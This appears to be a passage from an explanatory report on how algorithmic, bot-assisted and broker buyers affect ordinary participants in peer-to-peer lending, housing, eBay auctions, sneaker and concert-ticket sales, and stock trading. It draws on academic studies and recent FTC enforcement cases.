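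Institutions that picked their own loans earned no more, on average, than those that let Prosper's software buy for them, even though the loans they rejected did turn out worse. This is partly because they rejected only about 9% of the loans Prosper showed them. Avoiding 9% of loans that do 1.4 points worse raises the average return by about 0.13 points, which is easy to miss among hundreds of thousands of loans with very uneven results. Better judgement was worth little once Prosper had set prices fairly accurately. It could have been worth much more in an earlier market with cruder prices, so the findings after 2013 don't show that small lenders lost little in March 2013.

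Balyuk and Davydenko regard adverse selection as mostly solved, because the separate pools kept lenders who were skilled at picking loans away from everyone else. They admit that automated and manual lenders still compete inside the small lenders' pool, but set the problem aside because that pool supplies so little of Prosper's money. That is reasonable in a study of whether the platform can survive, but people who lend by hand still face this competition.

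That competition grew. Prosper gave ordinary lenders automatic tools such as Auto Invest, which buys slices of any loan that meets the lender's criteria. Balyuk and Davydenko take the share of the smallest loans that filled within three minutes as a sign of its use. That share rose from under 2% in 2011 to 26.5% in 2014 and nearly half in 2019. Such a tool lets small investors automate their lending without programming, which narrows the gap between them and large investors but opens one between small investors who use it and those who don't. Prosper also restricted what outside programs could do through the API. Wang and Overby report that both the wider access to tools and the restrictions seemed to make competition more even, but their conference paper omits the analysis, so the size of either effect is unknown.

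Institutions still supplied more than 90% of the money, but an episode in 2016 shows why such shares are a poor guide to crowding out. In February the rating agency Moody's warned that it might downgrade securities backed by Prosper loans. New lending fell by 83% within months, mostly because institutions that had let Prosper choose their loans stopped buying. Small lenders seem to have cut back too, but by less, so their share of the money rose from its usual 8% or so to 30.3% by July. If they had kept lending as many dollars as before, their share would have reached nearly half. Within half a year, their actual share had dropped below 8% again.

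Other lending sites went through similar changes. Institutions supplied 75% of the money at LendingClub, Prosper's main American rival, and 68% at Funding Circle in Britain. LendingClub took several steps to keep loans within reach of people without programs. According to one industry observer, many loans were still open 30 seconds after listing in March 2015, which is long enough for someone already at the screen with a fair idea of what to buy. Funding Circle went further and in September 2017 stopped letting investors pick individual loans. This ended the race for the best loans, but it also took the choice away from people who enjoyed picking loans or were good at it.

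### Buying houses against an algorithm

Home sellers choose among offers over weeks, so being first by a few seconds is worth nothing. Any advantage of software has to come from judging houses well, and from judging many of them in many places at once. *The Market Effects of Algorithms* (Raymond, 2025) studies what happened when companies with that ability entered local housing markets in Georgia, North Carolina, South Carolina and Tennessee.

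Pricing algorithms learn from past sales, and in these states the counties keep the records of who sold each house, its price and its number of bedrooms. Counties moved these records from paper to online databases at different times between the early 2000s and the late 2010s, and algorithms had little to learn from in a county until it did so. Raymond used this as a natural experiment, comparing counties that had digitized with counties that had not yet, across 6.7 million sales between 2009 and 2021.

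Raymond sorted the corporate buyers by hand, using company websites, public filings, news coverage and staff profiles. She classed 35 firms as algorithmic investors because they said they used predictive models to choose houses, or employed a team to build such models. Amherst Residential, for example, reported that its software evaluated about 500 new listings a day and gave its buyers a ranked list each morning. She calls the remaining firms human investors, and most of them are small local businesses whose owners visit the houses. She may have misclassified some firms, but the two groups do behave differently. Human investors made 35% of their purchases in the same zip code as their head office, compared with 3% for algorithmic investors.

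Algorithmic investors bought almost nothing in a county before it digitized its records. Their share reached about 1% of all sales in the year of the change and 2% within three years, by then about a fifth of all purchases by investors. A booming county might both modernize its records and attract investors. Clerks scanned the records in batches, so Raymond also compared houses within the same neighborhood. Algorithmic investors' share rose by 1.2 percentage points among houses already in the database but hardly rose among those still on paper, whereas a local boom would have raised both. This design is stronger than the one for Prosper, because the clerks' progress determined which group each house was in before any investor arrived.

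#### Human investors moved to other houses

Raymond finds no change in human investors' total purchases and concludes that algorithms did not push them out. This conclusion is less well supported than the rest of the paper. She cites estimates for it that she elsewhere describes as covering counties algorithmic investors never entered, so they can't show what happens when algorithms arrive. Her comparison within neighborhoods is better evidence. There, digitizing the records had either no effect on human investors' purchases or a small negative one. A modest loss is therefore possible, but it would be far smaller than the loss of 37 investors out of 40.

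After digitization, human investors changed which houses they bought. Raymond trained a model on sales from before digitization and used it to find houses whose prices were hard to predict from the records. The model came within 10% of the real price for about 90% of houses. Some of the rest had sold for much more than predicted, perhaps because of features missing from the records, such as a new kitchen or a quiet, sunny yard. Human investors bought about 25% more of these houses after digitization, while algorithmic investors bought hardly any. Human investors also bought about 25% fewer of the houses that had sold for much less than predicted.

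This is a sensible response, since the human investors moved to houses where visiting in person is more useful than having a database. But the prices of those houses rose too, by 4% according to the paper's introduction and about 7% in the detailed results, even though algorithms were nearly absent there. Raymond doesn't measure whether human investors earned less as a result. They may have stayed in business on thinner margins, which would still count as worse terms.

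#### Higher prices, and for whom

Families buying a home to live in made 89% of the purchases, and nearly all of them would count as unassisted. Average prices rose by about 3% after a county digitized, or roughly $6,000 on the average house of $207,000. Buyers bore that increase, and all of it went to sellers, who were usually also households without an algorithm. Assisted buyers therefore harm unassisted buyers and help unassisted sellers, and many families buy and sell within the same year.

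Black and Hispanic sellers gained more than white sellers. Before digitization, their houses sold for 5.8% less than similar houses sold by white owners in the same small neighborhood. Afterwards the gap was 3.2%. Algorithmic investors paid minority and white owners about the same for similar houses. They bought from minority owners twice as often as their overall market share would suggest, presumably because those houses were underpriced. But they made only 2% of purchases, too few to have closed much of the gap by themselves. Raymond attributes about 80% of the improvement to ordinary home buyers, who paid more for these houses than before. The change was concentrated among houses already in the database, which algorithmic investors could bid on, so she concludes that competition from them, or the threat of it, raised other buyers' offers.

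Algorithmic investors may instead be suffering from adverse selection, overpaying for houses that look cheap in a database but have faults, such as a smelly farm next door, that led better-informed human buyers to decline them. Raymond tested this in two ways. Adding features that software extracted from photographs of the outside of about 35,000 houses shrank the gap only from 5.9% to 5.1%, and adding photographs of the inside changed it little more. Algorithmic investors also earned about the same margin on houses bought from minority owners as on the others, which they would not have done if they had been buying hidden defects. This second test relies partly on tax valuations instead of actual resales, and the valuations can miss the same defects. Still, the two results together make overpaying an unlikely explanation.

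Raymond argues that buyers with 2% of sales could move average prices by 3% because few houses are for sale at any moment, so an extra bidder often sets the price even when somebody else wins. In *Dance with Algorithms*, Chen, Nie and colleagues (2023) found an effect of similar size from iBuyers, companies that use algorithms to value a house quickly, buy it and sell it on. They followed iBuyers as they spread across the United States and estimated that the companies raised home prices by 4.1% in the markets they entered.

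Both kinds of company brought a lot of money as well as software, and a rich firm bidding on thousands of houses without an algorithm would also push prices up. Raymond's best argument that the software mattered is that the racial gap narrowed, since extra money alone should have raised all house prices by about the same percentage. That argument concerns only which prices rose most, so it is unclear how much of the general 3% rise comes from better prediction and how much from more cash. The same is unclear for Chen and colleagues' estimate.

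Her data also come from an early stage in the 2010s, when a firm needed a team of specialists to build a pricing model, so she could identify the users by their staff. A home buyer who can ask an AI agent to estimate a fair price and find undervalued houses has some of the same advantage, but could hardly be identified that way.

### Losing at the last second on eBay

Human house investors adapted by switching to other houses, but people new to a market may not. eBay auctions end at a fixed time, which encourages people to bid at the last moment. This is called sniping, and people do it by hand or with programs that bid for them.

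Suppose someone who would pay up to $60 for a watch bids $40 and leads for three days. With two seconds left, a rival bids $45 and wins. She would have gone to $46 but had no time. She could have entered $60 at the start, and eBay would have raised her bid automatically, only as far as needed to stay ahead. Experienced bidders know this. Newcomers often bid as they would in a saleroom, raising their bid whenever someone tops it, and sniping, or bidding in the last seconds, works best against them.

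Backus, Blake and colleagues studied whether bidders come back after losing an auction suddenly. They reasoned that someone who leads for days starts to think of the item as hers, so the loss hurts more the longer she has led. How long she leads depends a good deal on when her rivals happen to bid, which she doesn't control. For every extra day in the lead, bidders who lost abruptly were 6 percentage points more likely to leave. The effect did not appear among bidders who lost after seeing competing bids early on.

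Among people who lost an auction, time in the lead predicts leaving eBay only for those whom the loss took by surprise, which supports the economists' account of disappointment. If the explanation were instead that people who bid early, and so lead for longer, differ from others in how likely they are to stay on eBay, time in the lead should predict leaving among all the losers.

More experienced bidders reacted less strongly. They may have learned to expect a late bid, or to enter their true limit at the start. Or the people who mind losing to a late bid may have already left. In either case, late bids mainly hurt newcomers, and a market needs newcomers to replace the people who leave.

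Software comes into this only indirectly. Backus and colleagues measure the effect of losing to a surprise late bid, which disappoints the loser as much whether a person or a program placed it. Programs probably make these surprises more common, because they let people bid late without being at a computer at the right moment, though how much more common is a separate question. The loss also differs from the one on Prosper, where no person could have been fast enough to get the loan. The eBay bidder could have won the watch with a better bid three days earlier, and she leaves eBay partly because nobody told her that.

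## Sellers' counts and court files on tickets and sneakers

Researchers have records of every Prosper loan and of millions of house sales, but nobody publishes a list of who bought each concert seat or each pair of limited-release shoes. Public information about ticket and sneaker bots comes mainly from sellers, who count the bots they have stopped, and from lawsuits against ticket brokers, firms that buy tickets to resell them.

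### Counting bots at a sneaker launch

Nike sells its most sought-after shoes through its SNKRS app. Nike says on a customer help page that bots make up about 10% to 50% of launch entries, depending on the shoe's popularity, and that it stops as many as 12 billion bot "calls" a month. It received almost 3.8 million entries for one 2022 shoe, the Travis Scott x Air Jordan 1 "Reverse Mocha", and identified almost 1.9 million of them as bots, according to Hypebeast's *Nike SNKRS Receives Almost 12 Billion Bot Entries Per Month*.

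That headline wrongly describes calls as entries. Twelve billion bot entries a month would take more than 6,000 launches as heavily attacked as the "Reverse Mocha". A call is a single message from a program to Nike's computers, and a bot may send hundreds of them to enter once. A bot that checked the app every second would make about 2.6 million calls a month, so about 4,600 such bots could produce all 12 billion. In 2022 Nike said it removed up to 20 million bot submissions a month, according to Hypebeast's *Nike Discusses How It Protects SNKRS Releases From Bots*. That number is closer to what a customer wants to know, but it still counts attempts, and neither figure measures how many shoes bots bought.

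The entries for a single shoe are more useful, because they allow a rough estimate of how much bots reduce everyone else's chances. If Nike had 50,000 pairs and drew the winners at random, each of the other 1.9 million entrants would have a 1.3% chance with all the bots left in and a 2.6% chance with every bot removed. Lucy Rouse, who ran the app, put the removal rate at up to 98%. At 98%, the remaining 38,000 bot entries would win about one pair in 50, and everyone else's chance would be only slightly below 2.6%. On these figures, people lose almost entirely because 1.9 million of them want 50,000 pairs, which is also the explanation Nike gives its customers.

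But Nike can calculate a removal rate only for bots it eventually recognises. If another 500,000 of the supposedly human entries came from bots it never recognised, bots would win more than a quarter of the pairs and the calculated removal rate would still be 98%. Nike can also mistake a customer's entry for a bot's. It then counts her as a stopped bot, and she loses her chance to win a pair.

Nike also has a reputation to protect. Reporting many attacks helps it explain to customers why they keep losing, and reporting a high removal rate helps reassure them that the next launch will be fair. These motives don't make the figures false, and Nike does admit that a small fraction of bot entries may succeed in any launch. Outsiders could check the claim by tracing resold shoes back to the accounts that won them, but they would need account records that only Nike has.

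### Fifty seats in a hundred

Investigators with legal powers can obtain records like these. Eric Schneiderman, then New York's attorney general, investigated ticket sales for more than three years. His office subpoenaed documents and data and took testimony, and he published the results in January 2016. In the best-known case, one broker bought 1,012 tickets to a U2 concert at Madison Square Garden in a minute, despite a limit of four per customer, according to the ABA Journal's *New York AG says ticket sales for concerts, sporting events is a 'fixed game'* (2016). On the same day, this broker and others bought 15,000 tickets to the band's North American shows.

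Schneiderman also found that more than half of all seats usually went to industry insiders before the public sale began, according to Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *AG says legal changes needed to beat ticket-buying 'bots'* (2016). In a hall with 10,000 seats, for example, the venue and the artist might hold back 5,500. A bot that then bought 1,000 tickets would get 10% of the hall's seats but 22% of those on public sale. Fans who found the concert sold out could not tell how many seats had gone to the bot and how many to insiders.

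Insiders' share may have changed in the decade since. It still matters for any estimate of crowding out, because removing every bot would improve fans' chances at the 4,500 seats but still leave them unable to get the rest.

### What the BOTS Act forbids

Congress passed the Better Online Ticket Sales Act, or BOTS Act, later in 2016. It covers tickets to public events at venues that hold more than 200 people, so it doesn't apply to sneakers. The Act bars "any person" from getting around a control that a ticket seller uses to enforce posted purchase limits or rules on the order in which people buy. It also bars people from selling tickets obtained this way if they took part in getting around the control, could have controlled that conduct, or should have known about it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, enforces the Act and can ask a court for fines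 of up to $53,000 per violation.

The Act doesn't mention bots, apart from the acronym in its title. If a concert has a limit of four tickets, a fan whose program buys two in her own name without bypassing any of the seller's controls doesn't violate the Act, but a man who buys 20 by hand under five names does.

The FTC's first cases, in 2021, involved bots in the ordinary sense, though the cases since 2025 look different. In 2021 the FTC accused three New York brokers of using automated software to buy tens of thousands of tickets. They agreed to a judgment of more than $31 million but had to pay only $3.7 million because they could not afford the rest.

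### Key Investment Group

In August 2025, the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker, alleging that it had bought at least 379,776 tickets from Ticketmaster in just over a year for nearly $57 million and resold some of them for about $64 million. Ticketmaster, which sells tickets for about 80% of major American concert venues, limits purchases and checks names, cards and phone numbers. The FTC says Key got past these checks by using thousands of accounts, many of them in invented names or bought from strangers.

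For a Taylor Swift concert in March 2023, Key allegedly used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets, despite a limit of six. That is fewer than six per account on average, so Ticketmaster would have had to notice that the accounts belonged together to enforce the limit. Across 38 Swift concerts, Key paid an average of $327 a ticket and resold at an average of $861, based on the totals in Music Business Worldwide's *Trump targets scalpers*.

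A Bruce Springsteen concert that September was much less profitable. According to the FTC, Key used 277 accounts to buy 1,530 tickets and made $20,901, or about $14 a ticket. That fits the prediction that reselling pays little when the original price is already close to what buyers would pay. The number of tickets a broker takes is also a poor guide to how much fans lose, since the 1,530 Springsteen tickets cost fans far less in markups than the 273 Swift tickets, on which Key took in $119,227.

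Key's defence is that it used no bots. It sued the FTC first, in July 2025, arguing that its practices were standard among ticket resellers, according to Pollstar's *Secondary Seller Sues FTC To Stop BOTS Act Enforcement* (2025). Key Investment Group's *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), filed in November in the FTC's case, rests on the claim that Congress meant the Act for people who use bots. The company also argued that Ticketmaster knew what brokers were doing and encouraged it.

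On April 29, 2026, a federal judge rejected the request in *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC* (U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland). He relied on the words "any person", reasoning that people working together can do the same harm as a program and that the title of a law can't narrow its text. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who drafted the Act, had told him in a brief that she never meant it to cover only bots. The judge found the text clear enough without her account, which is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2016 because she gave it ten years later.

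For this court, the ruling settles what the Act covers but not whether Key broke it, because at this stage a judge has to assume that the allegations are true. The court has yet to decide whether Ticketmaster condoned the purchases, but the judge said that the Act applies however strictly a seller enforces its rules. In June he also reversed an earlier decision and dismissed Key's own suit against the FTC, Koenig (2026) reported in *BOTS Act Judge Reverses, Tosses Challenge To FTC Case*. Key can still raise its constitutional arguments as a defendant.

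The size of the operation is also less certain than the FTC's announcement suggests. The judge's summary of the same complaint lists 107,265 tickets and about $5.7 million in revenue for nearly the same period. That is $53 a ticket, but Key paid about $150 a ticket on average, so the $5.7 million is probably profit. The 107,265 may be the tickets for which the FTC can show that Key exceeded a limit, but the judge does not explain the difference.

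### Elite Events and REPS

In July 2026, the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) accused Elite Events, a Georgia broker, of exceeding the ticket limit at 2,431 events between 2022 and 2025. The broker allegedly bought 86,869 tickets to those events and made more than $3.5 million, or about $40 a ticket.

For a Metallica concert in Virginia, Elite used 75 accounts to buy 277 tickets. The limit was six in the general sale and lower in the earlier sales for fan-club members and then for students at the host university. Elite still bought 113 of its tickets in the first two days of those early sales. It paid $50 to $270 a ticket and resold them for $100 to $400. For a Benson Boone concert in Arkansas, where the limit was also six, 55 accounts bought at least 327 tickets, close to the 330 that 55 people could have bought within the limit.

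The "agents" mentioned throughout the FTC's filings on Elite were people. Elite hired hundreds of them, many in Egypt and the Philippines, told them each day which concerts to buy tickets for, and paid them a share of the resale profit. Its job advertisements promised $400 to $600 in a good week for buying 80 to 120 tickets, which works out to $5 a ticket. The operation also used software, mostly to make one buyer look like several.

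The FTC announced the suit and a settlement together. Elite and its two owners accepted a penalty of more than $10.7 million but will pay only $300,000 because they cannot afford more. The rest falls due if they lied about their finances. They also agreed to a permanent ban on exceeding ticket limits and on using more than one account to get round them. No court has tried the allegations. The $300,000 is less than a tenth of the profit the FTC says Elite made, so a fine of this size would do little to deter another broker, though the ban may matter more to the owners.

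In the largest case, the Justice Department and the FTC sued REPS & Company of San Diego on October 15, 2026. The government alleges that since 2022 the company has spent more than $1.3 billion on over 18.5 million tickets to at least 83,500 events, and has made at least $120.8 million, according to *Ticket Broker Used 1,300 Accounts to Make $833K Off One Beyoncé Concert* (Giacomazzo, 2026). The company bought 7,624 tickets to the Beyoncé concert, which was in Kansas City in 2023. It allegedly used 700 accounts to buy 5,430 tickets to a Pitbull concert near Syracuse, New York, for a profit of about $120,000.

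These are allegations, and WSOC-TV's *US government tries to crack down on alleged resale ticket schemes* (2026) noted that the company had not responded publicly two days after the suit. It also said the company used "thousands of accounts, or bots", but an account is not a bot, and the government describes hired workers in the Philippines, much as in the Elite case.

If the $120.8 million covers all 18.5 million tickets, REPS made about $6.50 a ticket, so the best-known examples, Beyoncé at $109 a ticket and Pitbull at $22, are far from typical. REPS bought an average of about 220 tickets per event and presumably lost money on many events. Some fans at those events may have paid less than face value.

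### Many names and few AI agents

In these recent cases, the brokers' main advantage was the number of names they could buy under. Speed helped too, because they bought in the first days or minutes of a sale, but hundreds of people who start at once and click by hand can also be quick.

The cases are only partly about assisted buyers, and are better evidence of what happens when sellers can't tell how many customers they have. A fan with a good AI agent but only one account would not have had Elite's advantage, and a fan without an agent would still have lost to Elite's hired buyers.

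Most of the purchases in these suits also date from 2022 to 2025, before AI agents that could complete a purchase by themselves were common, so they don't show how often such agents buy tickets in 2026. Elite paid hired buyers about $5 a ticket, and an AI agent able to get through a checkout could reduce that to cents. Brokers could then profit from tickets with a markup too small to be worth an employee's time. This is a guess about costs, and it assumes that ticket sellers cannot tell the agents from people.

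The Maryland ruling makes it unlikely that a broker could escape the Act by using an AI agent, because the judge asked who got round the controls, not how. An ordinary fan's position is less clear. Her agent might buy two tickets in her name after getting past a test that the seller uses to keep programs out of the queue. That test may count as a control on the order of purchase, in which case getting round it would be illegal even though she stayed within the ticket limit.

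### The seller's own part

In September 2025, the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation. They allege that Ticketmaster knew brokers were using thousands of accounts, let them resell the tickets on its own site, and collected fees on both the original sale and the resale. According to the FTC, an internal review found that five brokers controlled 6,345 accounts and held 246,407 tickets to 2,594 events. A senior executive wrote in an email that the companies "turn a blind eye as a matter of policy" to brokers who exceed ticket limits. The FTC also says that in 2021 Ticketmaster decided against using an outside company to check buyers' identities because this was "too effective".

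A federal judge refused to dismiss the suit in September 2026, and it will now move to the exchange of evidence (Houghton, 2026, *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*). Ticketmaster said it still expected the suit to fail. As with Key, the judge has not decided whether the allegations are true. The quoted phrases come from internal documents the FTC selected, and Ticketmaster will have a chance to put them in context.

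Live Nation filed its answer in October. According to Houghton (2026), in *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act*, the company argues that Congress wrote the Act to protect ticket sellers from brokers, and that the FTC has turned it against the sellers. The company adds that a seller with no purchase limits can't break the Act, because there are no limits to get round. If a seller becomes liable whenever a broker gets past its limits, it would be safer to have none.

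A rule that punished every failure would have that problem. But the FTC charges that Ticketmaster knew about particular brokers and helped them sell, and a seller could avoid that charge without abolishing its limits. Artists who want fans to get low prices would also object if a seller abolished them.

Live Nation says that Ticketmaster has spent more than $1 billion since 2010 on fighting ticket resellers and blocked nearly 260 million bot attempts a day in 2025. Like Nike's 12 billion calls, the 260 million figure is a count of attempts, and about 3,000 programs that each tried once a second would be enough to produce it. It also reveals little about brokers who hired people, because a worker in the Philippines who logs in to a valid account and buys six tickets would not be counted as a bot attempt.

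Ticketmaster's interests are also more mixed than Nike's, because it earns fees on resale. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *So Casually Cruel* (2026), a report by Democratic staff, cites a 2022 agreement that gave Ticketmaster 90% of the revenue from one partner's concert resale fees for ten years. It also describes the company pushing artists to allow resale earlier. The staff wanted Live Nation broken up and chose their evidence accordingly, but the documents came from the company. A seller that profits from resale has less reason to count brokers' purchases carefully, and may have a reason to avoid counting them carefully.

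### What resale costs fans

Even a complete count of brokers' purchases would not show how much harm they do, because most of the tickets reach fans in the end. In *Resale and Rent-Seeking*, Leslie and Sorensen (2014) tried to estimate the effect of resale on everyone involved. They fitted a model to records of original sales and resales for major rock concerts in the summer of 2004. In the model, fans and brokers decide how much effort to put into getting tickets, knowing that they can resell them later.

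Resale raised the value of the seats to audiences by an estimated 5% on average, because tickets moved to people who wanted them more. The extra effort people made to get underpriced tickets offset an estimated third of that gain. If a concert's seats would have been worth $1 million to the audience without resale, resale would raise that to $1.05 million, and the extra effort would offset about $17,000 of the increase.

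Resale can raise total value and still leave fans worse off, depending on who resells. Suppose a seat costs $50, and Ann would pay up to $60 for it and Beth up to $200. Without resale, each has an even chance of getting the seat. Ann would gain $10 from it and Beth $150, so their expected combined gain is $80. Now suppose a broker always gets the seat first and sells it to Beth for $180. The seat always goes to the fan who values it most, but the fans' combined gain falls to $20 and the broker makes $130. If Ann had bought the seat and sold it to Beth at the same price, the fans would have kept the whole $150.

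In early slides for *The Welfare Effects of Ticket Resale*, a draft of the same work, the two economists similarly concluded that if reselling were almost free of cost and trouble, the fans who attend, like Beth, would lose the most. They call their estimates preliminary, and in 2004 resale was too limited to affect overall welfare much. Reselling has since become far easier, so the result for a nearly cost-free market is probably more relevant now, though it comes from a model of old data, not from observing today's fans.

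A much larger and more recent estimate comes from Brian Shearer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group at Vanderbilt University. In *How to Save Audiences $11 Billion on Live Events*, Shearer (2026) estimates that middlemen cost American audiences over $11 billion a year. Axios' *Ticketing fees and resale upcharges cost fans $11.3 billion, Vanderbilt finds* (2026) divides the $11.3 billion total into $6.8 billion in excess fees and $4.5 billion in inflated resale prices.

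So 60% of the estimate has nothing directly to do with brokers or bots. Ticket sites charged $13.6 billion in fees, and Shearer counts half of that as excess. He proposes capping fees at 10% of the price, and treating 15% as reasonable would give a smaller excess. The charges themselves are not in dispute. The US Government Accountability Office found in *Event Ticket Sales* (2018) that fees averaged 27% of the ticket price on original sales and 31% on resales, though it warned that its sample was not representative.

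The other $4.5 billion is the $4.9 billion buyers paid above face value, minus the $414 million they saved on tickets sold below it. Treating all of this as a loss assumes that the same seats would otherwise have sold at face value. If brokers disappeared, artists might raise their prices, and fans would then pay part of the markup to the artists.

The assumption also holds better for fans as a group than for any one fan. If every seat sold at face value, audiences would pay $4.5 billion less, but some of the seats would go to different people. Someone who paid $500 for a $100 ticket didn't necessarily lose $400, because without the broker she might have had no ticket. The estimate leaves out fans who gave up on buying a ticket, since they paid nothing.

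The $4.5 billion figure also doesn't separate tickets that brokers got by breaking a limit from those they bought within the rules, or by hand. Ordinary fans resell tickets too, and the Senate staff found that by September 2022 their resales on Ticketmaster were on course to exceed $2.2 billion that year. If the $4.5 billion includes markups on fans' own sales, that money went to other fans, as in the example of Ann and Beth. The share due to bots and false accounts could be most of the $4.5 billion or a small part of it.

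### Who would have bought the tickets otherwise

In the Elite complaint, the FTC claims injury to consumers who "otherwise may have been able to purchase" the tickets at lower prices. Stereogum's *DOJ Sues Scalper For Illegally Buying 18.5M Tickets* (2026) quotes almost the same words from the REPS complaint. The wording is cautious because a broker's records show which tickets it bought but not who would have bought them otherwise.

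If REPS had not bought its 7,624 Beyoncé tickets and ordinary fans had bought them all, two each, about 3,800 more fans could have bought at the original price. But other brokers were trying for the same seats, and if they had bought a fifth of those tickets, the number would fall to about 3,050. If 100,000 fans were trying, each one's chance of getting tickets would have been about 3 percentage points higher, and nobody could say which fans lost out to REPS. Many of those who did probably paid more for a ticket later, and some may have bought it from REPS.

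Wang and Overby could compare Prosper's market before and after an upgrade gave programs better access. The ticket cases don't allow that comparison. The FTC chose brokers because they had bought many tickets, and it took its examples from their most profitable or most crowded events, so the cases can't be averaged into a rate for all concerts. A fair comparison would need similar concerts with and without strict checks on who is buying, and a record of who got in and what they paid.

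Ticketmaster could have made such a comparison in 2021 by trying the outside identity check on half the dates of a tour. The difference between the two halves in accounts, resales and prices would have answered much of the question. The FTC's suit may produce a similar comparison if the company's records show that it tightened its checks for some events and not for others.

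## Trading records from stock, derivatives and prediction markets

Exchanges for shares, derivatives and bets keep fuller records than ticket sellers and brokers do. The records often show what kind of trader was on each side of a trade, so researchers can compare small investors who trade by hand with the algorithms they trade against. Algorithms have probably made trading ordinary shares cheaper for small investors. In Indian options and on betting exchanges, small investors lose heavily and algorithms make much of the profit, although small traders also lost money before algorithms were common.

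### Cheaper trading in shares

Suppose a dealer, a firm whose business is to be always ready to trade, offers to buy a share at $49.99 and sell it at $50.01. An investor who buys the share and immediately sells it back loses two cents. This gap is the bid-ask spread, and it is the main cost of trading for someone whose broker charges no commission.

By the late 2000s algorithms had taken over trading on most exchanges, and the early evidence on trading costs was mostly favorable, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011), Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld studied a natural experiment from 2003, when the New York Stock Exchange began to update its price quotes automatically for some stocks before others. Algorithmic trading increased and spreads narrowed, mainly for shares in large companies. But this result is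 an average over all trades, including the many made by algorithms.

*Do Retail Investors Suffer from High Frequency Traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, first posted in 2012) examines a regulatory fee that Canada introduced in April 2012 on the messages trading firms send to exchanges. An ordinary investor sends a few messages a month, but an automated dealer sends enormous numbers because it keeps revising its offers. These dealers pulled back, and the number of trades, quotes and cancellations fell by 30%. According to the paper's current abstract, spreads across the market then widened by 13% and small investors paid 9% more in spread to trade.

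The size of the effect depends on the version of the study. The November 2013 draft of *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2013) put the rise in spreads at 9%. It found that institutions paid more for market orders, which trade at once at the best price on offer, while small investors paid the same as before. The size of the change between drafts is a reason not to rely on the 9%, but small investors' market orders did not become cheaper in either version when the algorithms pulled back.

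The fee fell mostly on firms that post offers, so the study measures what small investors lose when those firms pull back. A fee only on firms that trade against out-of-date offers might have helped small investors.

In *The Impact of High Frequency Traders on Retail and Institutional Traders*, a study of the Toronto Stock Exchange from 2006 to 2012, Malinova, Park and Riordan found that small investors lost money on their market orders, but that these losses closely followed the spread and declined over time. Much else happened in those years, including a financial crisis, so the decline can't be credited to algorithms alone. Malinova and Riordan (2013) found in similar records that small investors continued to lose money within the trading day while institutions made money.

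### Speed races in London

The race model described earlier predicts that firms racing to trade on public news impose a small cost on every ordinary trade. This cost was hard to measure because exchanges normally publish only successful trades and offers, which leaves out the losers of each race. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used about 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, covering 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015. The messages also recorded failed attempts, in which the exchange told a trader that an offer was gone or that it was too late to withdraw one. They counted a race when at least two traders acted on the same offer at almost the same instant, and some succeeded while others failed.

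Traders raced to exploit price differences in each of the 100 largest companies' shares 537 times a day on average, or about once a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by five to ten millionths of a second, and the average race lasted 79 millionths, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. A person needs about a fifth of a second to react. Races made up about 22% of the trading volume in these shares, and six firms won 82% of them.

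An average race is worth only about £2, and in about a fifth of races the winner was losing money a second later. Races in British shares still add up to about £60 million a year. Aquilina and colleagues extrapolate this to about $5 billion a year for stock markets worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. The extrapolation assumes that other stock markets resemble London's in the autumn of 2015.

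The direct losers are mostly slower firms. They had posted 58% of the offers taken in races, while the six fastest firms accepted about 80% of those offers. As in the race model, other investors pay for these losses through the spread. Aquilina and colleagues estimate this cost at 0.53 basis points, or 53 cents on a $10,000 trade with a total spread cost of about $3. They calculate that ending the races would make trading 17% cheaper if dealers passed on the whole saving.

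An investor who trades $10,000 of shares every week would lose about $28 a year this way. Aquilina and colleagues say ordinary households need not worry about it when planning their savings, which seems right. The cost is more noticeable for a pension fund, which would pay about $530,000 if it traded $10 billion of shares in a year. That amount is spread thinly over members who never see the charge.

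This is consistent with the evidence that algorithms narrowed spreads. Aquilina and colleagues note that most of the fall in trading costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, when computers were replacing people on trading floors. Firms competed over thousandths of a second about a decade before the study, and over millionths or billionths by 2021. So small investors' savings came from automation in general, and probably very little came from the last few millionths of a second.

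Small investors don't always do better when spreads narrow. In 2020 the Taiwan Stock Exchange replaced auctions held every few seconds with continuous trading. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* reports that shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade, but that faster traders captured more of the gains and individual investors in the smaller stocks lost more.

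### Why brokers fill small orders separately

In the United States, a broker usually sends a small customer's market order to a trading firm called a wholesaler, which fills the order itself at the exchange's price or slightly better. Wholesalers, which also use algorithms, want these orders because small customers rarely know that a price is about to move.

Suppose 100 people want to trade a share, and 20 of them know that its price is about to move by five cents. A dealer who can't tell them apart breaks even by charging everyone one cent, losing four cents to each of the 20 informed traders and earning one cent from each of the other 80. Now suppose a wholesaler takes 40 uninformed small investors off the exchange. The dealer still faces all 20 informed traders, so it has to charge the remaining 60 people about 1.7 cents each to break even. The wholesaler loses nothing to its customers,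 so it makes a profit if it charges anything above its running costs.

If wholesalers compete for small investors' orders, trading separately therefore protects those investors from paying for dealers' losses to better-informed traders. A wholesaler without competitors could charge 1.5 cents and truthfully advertise a better price than the exchange's, even though its customers would have paid only one cent if everyone had traded in the same place.

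In October 2012, Canadian regulators required private trading venues to improve on the exchange's price by a meaningful amount. Within weeks, these venues' share of trading fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, and more offers appeared on public exchanges. But small investors got smaller improvements on the exchange's price, and their brokers paid higher exchange fees. These investors seem to have been better off when brokers kept their orders separate from other traders' orders.

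Separation covers only orders to trade immediately. A limit order waits until somebody accepts the investor's price, usually on an exchange, where it is exposed to the same races as a dealer's offers. The small investors in Toronto used limit orders for 45% of their trading, and Malinova and colleagues describe the results for those orders as mixed.

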